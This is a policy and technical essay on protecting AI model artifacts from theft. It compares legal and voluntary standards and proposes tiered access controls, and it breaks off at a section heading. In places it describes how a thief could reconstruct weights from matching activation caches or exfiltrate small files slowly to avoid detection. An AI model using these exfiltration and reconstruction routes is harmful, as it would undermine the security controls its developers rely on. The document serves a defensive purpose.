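A dictionary's features start out as unlabeled, numbered directions. For each feature, researchers collect passages in which it is strongly active and ask a language model to describe what the passages have in common. They often store the passages with the descriptions so that colleagues can check the labels. Twenty passages of 100 tokens for each of a million features would take up about 8 GB.

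These collections of examples can be more sensitive than the dictionary itself, because anyone can read them without the model. The examples that Gao and colleagues printed include chat logs with usernames and timestamps. If a laboratory takes its examples from customer conversations, they may include medical details or passwords. The collections could also make hazardous material easier to find. For a feature that responds to descriptions of weapons production, the examples would be the most relevant passages from billions of tokens of text.

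A laboratory can train a dictionary on private text and take the example passages from another source. Ameisen and colleagues trained Haiku's transcoder on a mixture of pre-training and fine-tuning data, but the passages they published came from public datasets. Public text can also contain personal information, so someone still has to check it. Feature descriptions are usually safer than the passages, though a description of a very specific feature could name a person or a confidential project. A collection that quotes private or hazardous text should have the same controls as the source, even if the dictionary has weaker ones.

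### What companies have released

Companies have published many dictionaries, but most known examples are for models that anyone can download. OpenAI released dictionaries for GPT-2 small. For GPT-4, it released a website showing the features and example texts, but not the dictionary's weights. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) says the company shared its paper, code and visualizations to encourage further research.

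Google published the weights of both Gemma Scope collections. Lieberum and colleagues said that the high cost of training a full set of dictionaries was holding back research outside industry. The second collection, for Gemma 3, includes transcoders for every layer, and its licence allows reuse with attribution. Anthropic published examples of Claude 3.5 Haiku's features and diagrams of its computations. To help others repeat the work, Ameisen and colleagues also shared their interface code and advice on training transcoders, but the materials they list don't include the transcoders' weights.

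*Qwen-Scope*, the most recent of these releases, came out in May 2026 and contains 14 groups of dictionaries for seven Qwen models. The table includes both dictionaries and transcoders.

| Release | Weights published for | Other material published | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-2 small | GPT-4 features and example texts | Encourage further research |
| Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | Gemma 2 | Tutorial and demonstration | Make safety and interpretability research easier |
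| Ameisen and colleagues, 2025 | None listed | Haiku features and diagrams, training advice, interface code | Help others repeat the work |
| McDougall and colleagues, 2025 | Gemma 3 | Evaluations and tools | Enable and speed up research |
| *Qwen-Scope*, 2026 | Seven Qwen models | Examples of practical uses | Support research and model development |

All the models in the second column already had public weights, so publishing their dictionaries couldn't help anyone steal them. The releases are therefore weak evidence that publishing a dictionary for a secret model would be safe. They are also weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic withheld dictionary weights for security reasons, because the companies gave reasons only for what they shared.

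The GPT-4 and Haiku releases show that a company can let outsiders examine a secret model's features without giving them the dictionary's matrices. The company still has to check the example texts before publishing them, because they are the part most likely to contain private or hazardous material.

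## What laws, standards and company policies cover

Most published rules on AI security protect a model's "weights" or "parameters". These terms clearly cover the finished model, but a lab usually has to infer from context whether they also cover a checkpoint, an adapter or a student model. The draft SL5 standard goes further and lists some other kinds of file.

### What "weights" and "parameters" mean

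Anthropic's May 2025 report on ASL-3 describes weights as the "trained numerical parameters that embody our AI's intelligence and capabilities". A late checkpoint fits this description, since its numbers are trained and embody nearly all of the model's capabilities. Adapters and sparse dictionaries fit only half of it. Both consist of trained numbers, but an adapter embodies very little without the base model, and a sparse dictionary describes the model's activations and can't produce its answers. The report leaves customer data and intellectual property other than weights to the company's wider security programme.

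Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on July 8, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. In it, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on the ASL-3 protections. The policy refers to "theft of model weights" without defining weights. For the more dangerous capability thresholds, it also uses the wider phrase "unauthorized access to or modification of models", with stolen weights as one example. The wider phrase directly covers a student model, which is a model on any reading. But the phrase appears in Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone.

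California's SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish a framework for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic says that its framework covers how it protects model weights. A California State Assembly committee paper describes a bill that defines a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if the act has certain results. The enacted law's wording may differ. In a June 2026 policy proposal, Anthropic (2026) left out access alone and listed only exfiltration and deliberate, malicious modification. Under that part of the proposal, opening a checkpoint without permission but taking nothing would not count as an incident.

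Both definitions include modification, but it is unclear whether that covers secretly swapping the adapter on a running model. The swap changes the model's behaviour but leaves the base file unchanged, so it doesn't modify the model's weights if that term covers only the base file.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to "parameters". ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises what the code requires for unreleased models. Companies have to keep a secure internal register of every device and location that stores model parameters. They also have to prevent unauthorized copying to unmanaged devices, and unauthorized access to parameters in transit, at rest or in temporary storage. Companies should admit only people who need to enter a data centre, and should inspect the site for intruders and unauthorized devices.

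The register would improve security more than extra protection for the main copy, because a laboratory has to find all its copies before it can list them. The length of the list depends on how "parameters" is defined. Some laboratories send small patches between machines during reinforcement learning. These patches literally consist of parameters, but a register that covers only complete models will omit them.

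### How binding the EU code is

The Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to meeting obligations in the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance in other ways, and the European Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on August 2, 2026.

Signing the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives a company some legal protection, but it isn't clear how much. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that a company which follows the code complies with the EU AI Act. But the code itself, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A company that guarded its final weights but left late checkpoints on an ordinary research cluster would be unwise to rely on its signature.

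### When protection begins

ASIS International writes about unreleased models, while ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) refers to "unreleased model parameters". The two differ when a company sells access to a model, because it has released the model but not its parameters. If the rules applied only to unreleased models, they would stop protecting the weights on launch day, when the weights are as valuable as ever. ALLAI's wording therefore makes more sense. It also covers the checkpoints of a model with public weights, since these remain unreleased after the company publishes the final version.

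The required level of protection varies by company. According to ALLAI, the appropriate measures depend on a "Security Goal", and ASIS International says each company must specify the threat actors it intends to stop. Two companies could therefore both follow the code while protecting similar checkpoints against very different attackers.

The code gives companies good reasons to start protecting files before a model is finished. Samwald and colleagues expect companies to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. They also ask for lighter evaluations at trigger points, which a company can define by measures such as training compute or stage of development. A company that did this would already be testing some checkpoints, and the results would help it decide when the files from a run need stricter controls.

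Anthropic's 2025 policy also applied during training. The company committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safety and security measures, and keeping that commitment would almost certainly have required protecting their checkpoints. The 2026 policy is less clear about checkpoints. It requires public risk reports to cover all publicly deployed models, and internally deployed models that pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than the models in earlier reports. A stored checkpoint isn't deployed publicly or internally, so these rules alone wouldn't require Anthropic to describe how it protects one.

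### Which models are dangerous enough to count

The draft SL5 standard applies its strictest controls to "covered models", which Thiergart and colleagues define as frontier models that pass capability thresholds. They mainly have in mind a laboratory close to fully automating its own AI research. Each organisation sets its own thresholds, so two laboratories with equally capable models could set different ones, and a laboratory under commercial pressure could set them just high enough to exempt its best model.

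Because the definition depends on capability, it doesn't automatically cover everything made from a covered model. A student model that falls below the threshold isn't covered, and Thiergart and colleagues let lower-risk models run outside the isolated enclaves. Conversely, if a laboratory takes a model just below the threshold and trains it to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, the resulting variant might be covered even though its parent isn't.

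A threshold also needs a rule for how much effort goes into drawing out a model's abilities before measuring them. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, specified 1% of compute for this, the same share suggested earlier as a limit on low-compute improvements to a stolen file. The company dropped the figure in October 2024 and now aims to match the effort it expects from likely adversaries, because it had found that specific methods go out of date. The newer rule is more realistic but harder for an outsider to check. For artifacts, it would mean testing a checkpoint after the fine-tuning a thief would probably do.

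Thresholds based on training compute work badly for distilled models. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a 50-billion-parameter student trained on as many tokens as its trillion-parameter teacher uses about one-twentieth of the compute. A law with a threshold between those two amounts would cover the teacher and miss the student, however much the student had learned, unless it also counted the teacher's training. In its June 2026 proposal, Anthropic says that the compute needed to train a dangerous model may also fall over time, and suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

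### Files that aren't weights

Of all these texts, the draft SL5 standard has the widest scope. Besides covered models, Thiergart and colleagues count these as critical assets:

- AI research and software that could help an adversary develop comparable capabilities
- inputs that someone could use to poison a model or give it a backdoor
- outputs that someone could use to distil or reverse-engineer a model

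Stored teacher answers and output scores belong in the last group. Activation caches probably do too, because a thief who uses stored inputs and outputs to solve for a weight matrix is reverse-engineering the model, even though activations aren't outputs in the everyday sense. Dictionaries and transcoders fit better under research, but only if they would help someone build a comparable model.

The draft gives much less guidance on protecting these other assets. Thiergart and colleagues designed its limit on data leaving the weight enclaves to prevent the theft of covered models. They suggest removing a model's reasoning from its answers before the answers leave the enclaves, but present this as a way to save bandwidth. It would also keep the most useful text from anyone hoping to train a student model. The limit doesn't mention the caches that researchers produce inside the enclaves, so a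 small cache could perhaps leave without anyone asking what a thief could compute from it.

The standard also concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, and no laboratory has to adopt it. Its acknowledgements include security chiefs from OpenAI and Anthropic, who don't necessarily endorse all of it. Even the building requirements vary according to whether a laboratory is worried only about the theft of weights and encryption keys or also about sabotage and the theft of research.

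In October 2024, Anthropic published non-binding plans for several clearance levels and for compartments based on the type of asset. The plans named training techniques and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) as sensitive, and included monitoring access to "high value IP" as well as weights. A full set of transcoders could reasonably count as high-value intellectual property, but the plans leave this unclear.

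The same month, Anthropic revised ASL-2, its lower set of safeguards, to remove a commitment to protect against distillation attacks. It said that distillation remained a concern for more capable models, but that models under ASL-2 had not yet reached potentially harmful thresholds. That reason is sensible for weak models, but the ASL-3 standard that followed for stronger models focuses on weights, so it gives little guidance on protecting their stored reasoning.

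The 2026 policy could widen the gap. As part of its plans for models that can automate AI research, Anthropic intends to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to check them for security threats and other problems. This should make it easier to catch an insider stealing files. But the logs might also put model outputs and training settings from across the company in one place, which would make them more attractive to a thief.

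### How far each text reaches

In the table below, only the second column reports what the sources state. The other columns are inferences about each kind of artifact.

| Text | Stated scope | Checkpoints and complete variants | Adapters | Students | Activation caches | Sparse dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 report, Anthropic | Model weights | Yes, if as dangerous as the final model | Unclear | Only if dangerous enough themselves | No | No |
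| July 2026 policy, Anthropic | Theft of weights; in places, unauthorized access to models | Yes, if as dangerous as the final model | Unclear | Only if dangerous enough themselves | No | No |
| Draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues | Models above a set threshold, research, software, inputs and outputs | Yes, if above the threshold | Possibly, as research | As models, only if above the threshold | Probably, as outputs | Possibly, as research |
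| EU code, as summarised by ASIS International | Parameters of unreleased models | Yes | Probably | Only if the code applies to the student | No | No |
| California bill, California State Assembly | Weights of a frontier model | Probably | Unclear | Only if the student is a frontier model | No | No |

The "No" entries for activation caches assume that nobody can compute the weights from them. If a thief steals matching inputs and outputs and uses them to solve for the weight matrices, no weights file has left the lab. Read literally, California's definition covers the theft of weights but not of a cache. A court or regulator might well treat the two as equivalent, but a lab can't count on knowing that in advance.

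### The case for a broad reading

The best argument for reading "weights" broadly is that the reason for protecting the final weights also applies to near-copies. A thief with last week's checkpoint or a 4-bit copy can escape the company's safeguards just as easily as one with the final weights. If "weights" meant only the released file, a laboratory could comply by guarding that file while dozens of near-copies sat on less secure servers.

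The European code supports this approach. Samwald and colleagues want its terms interpreted in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risks. They think this is especially important because AI develops so quickly. An interpretation that left out late checkpoints would defeat the code's purpose.

The ordinary meaning of "weights" also supports treating adapters as weights. An adapter consists of parameters that the laboratory trained, and merging them into the base model clearly produces weights. It would be strange if the same parameters became sensitive only because an engineer had saved them in a different format.

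### The case for a narrow reading

The texts give some support to reading "weights" narrowly. Thiergart and colleagues list research and outputs separately from covered models, and Anthropic distinguishes weights from its other intellectual property. If "weights" included everything that could help someone rebuild a model, there would be little need for the other categories. Staff also need to know whether a rule covers a file before they save it, and a rule covering anything useful to a thief would be hard to apply on a busy research cluster.

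Another reason is that registering every adapter from a quick experiment would take time away from guarding the files that matter. In May 2025, 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked in security and related roles, so their time is limited. Samwald and colleagues also accept that companies should match their precautions to the risk.

Defining "weights" more broadly can unintentionally weaken a policy. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers theft by "basic" insiders, people without even temporary access to systems that process weights. It excludes "sophisticated" insiders, who have such access or can request it. If adapters and small student models counted as weights, every researcher who worked with them would become a sophisticated insider. The standard would then protect more files, but it would no longer cover attempts by these researchers to steal the final model, even if they had only worked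 with a harmless adapter.

### A workable definition

On balance, "weights" should include every file that works as a complete copy or close variant of the protected model. The reasons for guarding the final weights apply almost unchanged to these files, which a lab can identify fairly easily. A student model has its own weights, which the lab should judge by what the model can do. Extending the term to dictionaries and single-layer caches would mostly cause confusion, since a lab can protect those as research or stored outputs.

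Adapters and matching sets of caches are harder to classify because their value depends on what else a person can open. A lab could cover both by defining protected weights as any file, or any set of files open to one account, from which someone could run a covered model or compute its parameters. An adapter would then count as protected weights only for employees who can also open the base model, and a cache of inputs only for those who can also open the matching outputs.

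This definition covers exact recovery but not a rival who trains a new model on stolen outputs. To cover that case, a laboratory needs a separate clause on outputs like the one in the SL5 draft, preferably with rules on who may open them and how much they may copy. The laboratory can adopt either clause without waiting for legislation, because it already chooses its own thresholds under the draft standard and writes its own security policy.

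## Sorting artifacts into access tiers

A lab that produces thousands of files can't decide access to each one individually, so it needs a few tiers, each with fixed rules on who may use a file, where, and with whose approval. Organisations already do this with ordinary data. For example, *Data Security Levels*, from Australia's Department of Home Affairs, describes labels from 0 to 5+ that indicate how to store and share data. The four-tier scheme below applies the same idea to model artifacts. It is an illustration with invented cut-off points, not an existing standard.

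### Four tiers from two tests

The scheme uses the capability test, the reconstructability test and the saving. The saving is the share of the cost of matching the protected model that a thief avoids by having the file.

| Tier | What a thief could do with the file | Where people may use it, and with what approval |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Run a model about as good as the protected one after cheap training, compute the protected weights, or save at least 90% of the cost | Isolated enclave only, with a second person's approval for each use |
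| 3 | Run a model better than the best public one, save 10% to 90% of the cost, or compute protected weights by adding other files from below Tier 4 | Isolated network, with a second person's approval for each copy |
| 2 | Gain little without a Tier 4 file | Secure research systems, for named members of a project |
| 1 | Gain nothing much, even with the protected model | Company systems, for any employee |

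A file goes into the highest tier whose description it fits. Estimates of the saving are rough, so a file near a boundary belongs in the higher tier. A file can also move to a higher tier if it contains private data or hazardous text, or if it is used in a live safeguard.

Activation caches need more protection than adapters, which is one reason Tiers 2 and 3 need to be separate. The base model that an adapter needs is already in Tier 4, but another team may have left the outputs that match a cache of inputs on the same research cluster.

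The University of Colorado's *Data Classification Overview* advises staff to classify data by the harm its disclosure could do, not by who currently has access. That is sensible for single files, but an account that can open both the cached inputs and the cached outputs of a matrix has Tier 4 access, regardless of how each cache is labeled.

### Where each artifact goes

The table gives each artifact's tier after review, assuming the protected model is secret and the file contains no private or hazardous text unless noted.

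| Artifact | Tier | Main reason | What would change the tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights, base model, late checkpoints | 4 | Nearly or fully as capable as the protected model | Publication of the model |
| Reinforcement learning checkpoints and weight patches | 4 | The patches bring an older copy up to date | Publication of the newer weights |
| Early checkpoint no better than public models | 2 | Worth little without the later updates | Better results after further training |
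| Optimizer state | 4 | The laboratory stores it with its checkpoint | Separate storage |
| Complete variants, including 8-bit and 4-bit copies | 4 | They keep the parent's abilities | Compression that ruins the model even after repair |
| Adapter from a quick experiment | 2 | Useless without the base model | A leak or planned release of the base model |
| Adapter that holds months of training | 4 | Very valuable if the base model leaks | A public model with the same skills |
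| Student better than the best public model | 3 | Its own capability | Near-equality with its teacher on a dangerous task |
| Full reasoning, marked attempts, full output scores | 4 | Training data that no customer can buy | A small sample, or only the top 16 scores |
| Ordinary answers from a released model | 1 | Customers can buy the same text | Private or hazardous content |
| Activation cache from one place in one layer | 3 | Other caches could complete the input–output pairs | Access to those caches from the same account |
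| Matching inputs and outputs, transcoder caches | 4 | A thief could solve for weights or train replacement layers | For transcoder caches, a test in which replacement layers fail |
| Key–value cache from customer conversations | 3 | A thief could recover the conversations | Access to the matching attention inputs |
| Sparse dictionary for one layer | 2 | Describes vectors that only the model can compute | Storage with the feature strengths |
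| Transcoder for one layer | 3 | Part of a set that imitates much of the model | Access to the whole set |
| Transcoders for every layer | 4 | Unknown saving, possibly large | Evidence that the saving is small |
| Research probe or steering vector | 1 | Easy to remake for anyone who has the model | Use in a live safeguard |
| Feature descriptions and example texts | As source text | People can read them without the model | Examples from public text |
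| Encrypted weights | 2 | Noise without the key | Theft of the key |
| Key to those weights | 4 | Opens the whole model | Destruction of every copy it opens |

The evidence for some of these placements is much stronger than for others. Good evidence supports putting a 4-bit copy in Tier 4, but the full set of transcoders is there only because nobody has measured what a thief would save by stealing it.

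### A new file starts in its parent's tier

Until someone reviews it, a new artifact should take the tier of the model or file it was made from. If it was made from several, it should take the highest of their tiers. For example, a dictionary trained on a cache from the protected model starts in Tier 4 and moves to Tier 2 only after someone has reviewed it.

This default works only if the laboratory knows each file's parents. The record for each artifact should name:

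- the exact version of every model and file that went into it
- the source text and, for a cache, the layer and the place in the layer
- the teacher and the starting model, if it is a student
- its current tier, and who chose that tier and why

Software should write most of this record, because the program that saves a file can usually list the files it has opened, while researchers asked to fill in a form will sometimes leave it blank.

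Staff can also use the records to trace which files were derived from a given file. If a base model leaks, security staff can within minutes list every adapter trained on it. If engineers find a hidden fault in a teacher model, they can identify all its student models.

The American government has a similar practice, called derivative classification. Someone who writes a new document from classified sources copies the sources' markings or follows a classification guide, which lists earlier decisions about particular kinds of information. According to a copy of the federal rules on CustomsMobile, each portion of a document has its own marking, and the whole document takes the highest level among them. By the same logic, a folder with a Tier 2 adapter and a Tier 4 merged variant belongs in Tier 4.

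ISOO's *Guidance on Executive Order 13526 "Marking Classified Information"* prohibits using a section of a changing document as a source for derivative classification if the writers can't mark that section. (ISOO, the Information Security Oversight Office, oversees classification across the government.) A laboratory could similarly refuse to train anything on a file if it can't identify the artifacts the file was made from.

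The comparison has limits because a dictionary doesn't contain the weights of the model it describes, whereas a paragraph copied from a secret document still contains the secret. Giving artifacts their parent's tier will therefore overrate many of them, and more often than copying a document's marking overrates a paragraph.

### Will everything end up in Tier 4?

The obvious objection is that almost every file in a laboratory descends from a protected model, so nearly everything will stay in Tier 4 if reviews are slow. Reviewers also have an incentive to leave it there, because they could lose their jobs over a leak but not over delaying a colleague's experiment.

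Government experience supports the objection. Overclassification was still one of the main concerns of the US Public Interest Declassification Board (PIDB) in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Federal News Network quotes an earlier report to the president from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which warned that too much classification "impedes the proper sharing of information necessary to respond to security threats".

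A laboratory can settle most cases in advance with its own classification guide. One entry might put any single-layer dictionary in Tier 2 if it was trained on public text and no safeguard uses it. Software could check those conditions against the parentage record and assign the tier when it saves the file.

Suppose a lab produces 2,000 artifacts a week and each takes half an hour to review. Reviewing them all would take 1,000 hours a week, or 25 full-time reviewers. If the guide covers 95% of them, only the remaining 100 need review, which would take 50 hours a week, or slightly more than one full-time reviewer.

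The government also has guides, and ISOO lists guides and formal challenges to classification among the subjects of the federal rules, but overclassification persists. A laboratory has an advantage over the government because it can often test what a thief could do with a file, while an official can only guess what a foreign government would do with a document. The default is reasonable if the laboratory writes its guide first. Without one, researchers will probably wait for weeks or find ways around the rules.

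### Enclaves inside an isolated network

The March 2026 draft of the SL5 standard describes places where labs could keep artifacts in the upper tiers. Thiergart and colleagues propose a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside system. It could join several sites over encrypted links, including offices far from the data centre. The network contains weight enclaves, where all work with direct access to the weights takes place, from training to interpretability research. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

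Under the draft, only tested and cryptographically signed code may run in an enclave, and interactive coding is banned. This would be a big change for interpretability researchers, who often type a few lines, look at the result and decide what to try next. They would instead write a complete program outside the enclave, wait for approval, and then run it. The wider network would allow rapid prototyping, and experiments designed by AI models would run there in confined environments with few privileges.

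Thiergart and colleagues suggest sending totals instead of raw data out of an enclave to save capacity on its speed-limited connection. A powerful model could also send out only an experiment plan for a weaker model to carry out. Lower-risk models would run outside the enclaves. Anything too large for the connection would travel between enclaves on encrypted physical media.

In the four-tier scheme, Tier 4 artifacts would stay in the enclaves and Tier 3 artifacts in the surrounding network. Tiers 2 and 1 would be outside both. (This mapping is part of the illustration, since the draft has no tiers for artifacts.)

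The design is not yet normal practice. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* describes a plan to build a prototype data centre with leading laboratories in 2026. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading laboratories were between RAND's second and third levels, and said that some weights were still on researchers' own computers. That is her informal judgement, and it is over a year old.

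### Five levels for people

The draft also gives every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on its access to dangerous models and critical systems:

- SenL-1 covers basic company access, with a standard non-disclosure agreement and new background checks every 18 months.
- SenL-2 has the same kind of agreement, with periodic criminal checks and account audits as at SenL-1.
- SenL-3 adds duties to report foreign contacts and limits on second jobs.
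- SenL-4 adds notice of travel, and interviews with the employee and with people who know them.
- SenL-5 is for custodians of the weights, who accept intensive monitoring, new checks every 13 months and restrictions after they leave.

At least one SenL-5 custodian has to take part whenever two people authorise an operation on the weights.

The physical rules may undo some of this grading. Every access point to the isolated network must be in a hardened area, and only SenL-5 staff may enter such an area without an escort. Two authorised people must be there at all times. If these rules are read literally, a SenL-4 researcher who wants to look at one harmless dictionary on that network needs a SenL-5 colleague with her throughout. Labelling a dictionary Tier 2 would therefore gain a laboratory little unless it also had an approved way to move the file off the network.

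### Why small files need other controls

Thiergart and colleagues don't specify a speed limit, which should depend on the size of the model and the expected attacker. Suppose a laboratory chooses 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) per second. The last column below assumes that a thief uses only 1% of the connection to avoid detection.

| File | Size | At full speed | At 1% of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
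| Final weights | 1 TB | 9 days | 2.5 years |
| Sparse dictionary | 66 GB | 15 hours | 2 months |
| Student with 50 billion parameters | 50 GB | 11 hours | 6.6 weeks |
| Student with 7 billion parameters, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 47 minutes | 3.2 days |
| Small adapter | 200 MB | 2 minutes 40 seconds | 4.4 hours |
| Probe | 33 KB | 0.03 seconds | 3 seconds |

The limit gives security staff days to notice someone stealing the final weights, but a thief could copy the adapter in minutes. These files fall far short of the draft's condition that the model be much larger than the outputs crossing the boundary.

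Lowering the limit wouldn't help. To make the adapter take as long to transfer as the weights do now, the laboratory would have to cut the limit by a factor of 5,000, to 250 bytes a second. That is about 60 tokens of text a second, shared by everyone who uses the enclave.

Small files need controls that don't depend on size. The most useful is probably to let people run a file without reading it. A researcher could name an adapter in an approved program, which would load it inside the enclave and return only the results. The laboratory can also block any outgoing file that isn't in its register, and require a second person to approve the rest. The draft adds monitoring for unusual traffic and for data hidden inside ordinary outputs.

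None of this does much to protect research secrets. Thiergart said in her talk that they are much harder to protect than weights because a secret may be only a couple of lines of code.

### One research request

A hypothetical team wants to know how fine-tuning changes the invented model's internal features. It asks for activations from the end of layer 50 for a billion tokens, a dictionary trained on them, and two adapters. One adapter shortens answers, and the other, which took months to train, reduces refusals.

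| Item | Size | Tier | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 33 TB | 3 | Stay in the enclave |
| Dictionary | 66 GB | 2 | Leaves after review |
| Adapter for shorter answers | 4 GB | 2 | Stays in the enclave |
| Adapter for fewer refusals | 4 GB | 4 | Stays in the enclave |
| Summary of feature activity | 8 MB | 2 | Leaves |

Moving the activations across the boundary would take 306 days at full speed. The team could ask for them on a disk, but it doesn't need them outside the enclave because an approved program can train the dictionary inside it.

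Before saving the activations, the laboratory should search its records for other caches from layer 50. A thief needs four sets of vectors to solve for the layer's attention matrix, and colleagues may already have stored the other three. If the new cache covers the same text, a thief who stole all four sets could solve for the matrix. The equations work only when the vectors come from the same tokens in the same context, so the laboratory can prevent this with almost no extra effort by using different text.

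The dictionary can cross the boundary because it is of little use without the model. The record of which features were active on each token should stay inside, because the record and the dictionary together amount to a compressed copy of the cache. The team can take out two numbers per feature: how often it was active and how strongly on average. For a million features at four bytes per number, this is the 8 MB summary, which takes about six seconds to transfer across the boundary.

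The adapters are useless outside, where there is no base model to attach them to. The team can run both inside and take out a summary for each. The laboratory should also not give the team any merged variants, because anyone with a merged variant and its adapter could recover the base weights.

Even without the base model, the dictionary and adapters may reveal more together than separately. Some of an adapter's matrices add directly to the vectors the dictionary describes. Someone with both could compare the adapter's directions with the labelled features and perhaps work out what the fine-tuning was for. If a confidential client had paid for that training, the combination would be more sensitive than either file. American classification rules similarly allow a compilation to be classified at a higher level than any of its parts.

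### What the restrictions cost researchers

There is little good evidence on how much restricting access reduces productivity. Thiergart said that the extreme compartmentalization typical of government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* also treats keeping researchers productive as part of the difficulty of reaching the highest level. Both are judgements by people working on the problem, and neither is based on measurements. Anthropic's prototype isolated environments should eventually provide better evidence.

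Short approval delays could add up. A researcher who opens ten restricted files a day and waits 15 minutes for each approval spends two and a half hours a day waiting. She may also stop investigating questions that need a restricted file, which is harder to measure. A laboratory could at least record how long each request takes and how many researchers abandon their requests.

Open models can reduce the number of requests. The team in the example could run its whole study first on Gemma 3, for which Google has published both weights and dictionaries, and train its own adapters. It could work interactively without approvals, and would probably find most of its programming mistakes before submitting anything for the enclave. NTIA, an American government agency, has similarly argued that prohibiting open weights would make it harder to gather evidence about their risks.

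An open model is enough for developing a method, and often for studying how language models work in general. It can't show whether the protected model has a particular hidden fault, and a result from a small model may not hold for a much larger one. The team should ask for access to the protected model when its question is about that model, or when it needs to check a result from an open model at full scale.

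## When an artifact can be moved to a lower tier

A new file keeps its parent's tier until someone reviews it. The reviewer might lower the tier because open models have overtaken the file, or because the lab has published or deleted the parent model, removed dangerous knowledge from a variant, or reduced what a cache or log contains. These can all be good reasons, but they often justify less than they seem to.

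### Files that open models have overtaken

Strict controls on a file keep very little from a thief if a better model is free to download. American and European rules both include versions of this argument.

The American version appeared in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), which has since been rescinded. It would have required a licence to export the parameters of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations. It would have exempted any model trained with fewer operations than a developer would need to match the most advanced published model on an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. If matching that model took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, for example, the threshold would have risen to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>. The Bureau reasoned that nobody would have an incentive to divert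 a closed model when a stronger one was available worldwide.

The rule also exempted variants of published models if the extra training used no more than 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, or 25% of the matching figure if that was higher. In the example, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A company could have put a lot of private training into an open model and still exported the result without a licence, so a lab shouldn't copy this part of the rule for its own variants. Counting operations is also a crude way to judge checkpoints, because in a run of 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, every checkpoint from the first quarter falls below the basic threshold regardless of its capabilities.

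The EU code (Samwald et al.) exempts a model from its security commitment if the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Otherwise, the company has to protect the model until it makes the parameters downloadable or securely deletes them.

The exemption doesn't specify how to compare two models that are good at different things. A checkpoint might trail an open model on average but beat it at planning experiments with viruses. The code has a better test in another part, which covers when a company may skip repeated assessments. A company may treat a new model as "similarly safe" to one it has already assessed only if the new model scores no higher on any relevant benchmark, apart from trivial differences, and nothing else suggests a materially greater risk. A laboratory could apply the same test to a checkpoint, comparing it with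 the best open model for each dangerous task, since a thief can download several open models.

### How far behind open models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2025, it had estimated an average lag of three months.

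The lag is longer for some skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports mid-2026 cybersecurity tests of two open models. The better one, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 narrow tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got about as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on a cyber index. On a test of furniture assembly from photographs, open models were about seven months behind.

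A lab can use these figures to estimate roughly when a checkpoint might qualify for a downgrade. Suppose the lab fine-tunes an old checkpoint as a thief would, and it then performs like the best closed model of three months ago. If open models trail closed ones by four months, they should reach that level in about a month.

| The checkpoint performs like the best closed model of | Wait if open models trail by 4 months | Wait if they trail by 7 months |
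|---|---|---|
| Today | 4 months | 7 months |
| 3 months ago | 1 month | 4 months |
| 6 months ago | None | 1 month |
| 9 months ago | None | None |

If the checkpoint is better than any released model, the laboratory has to add its own lead to these lags, because they are all measured from release dates.

A laboratory can use a forecast like this to decide when to schedule a review, but not to replace one. In Epoch AI's May data, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 scored almost the same (150.0 and 149.7), although GPT-5 came out three months earlier. The open model Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6, came out in April 2026, about five months after GPT-5.1 but more than eight months after GPT-5. A laboratory that counted four months from GPT-5's release would have downgraded an equivalent checkpoint in December 2025, when DeepSeek-V3.2, a new open model, scored only 146.5. Even the April comparison was close,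 with overlapping plausible ranges of 146.4 to 157.6 for GPT-5 and 148.4 to 159.3 for Kimi K2.6.

The average lag of open models behind closed ones doesn't show how far they trail on a particular dangerous capability. AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other fields, and says they don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps in cyber ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. A checkpoint that has made such a jump could stay better at hacking than every open model long after open models have passed its average score.

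A checkpoint can still be dangerous even if an open model outperforms it. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates, at roughly $1,000 each. A slightly weaker checkpoint might also help an attacker. The only reason to downgrade it is that stealing it would add little to what attackers can already download.

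### When the parent model is published or deleted

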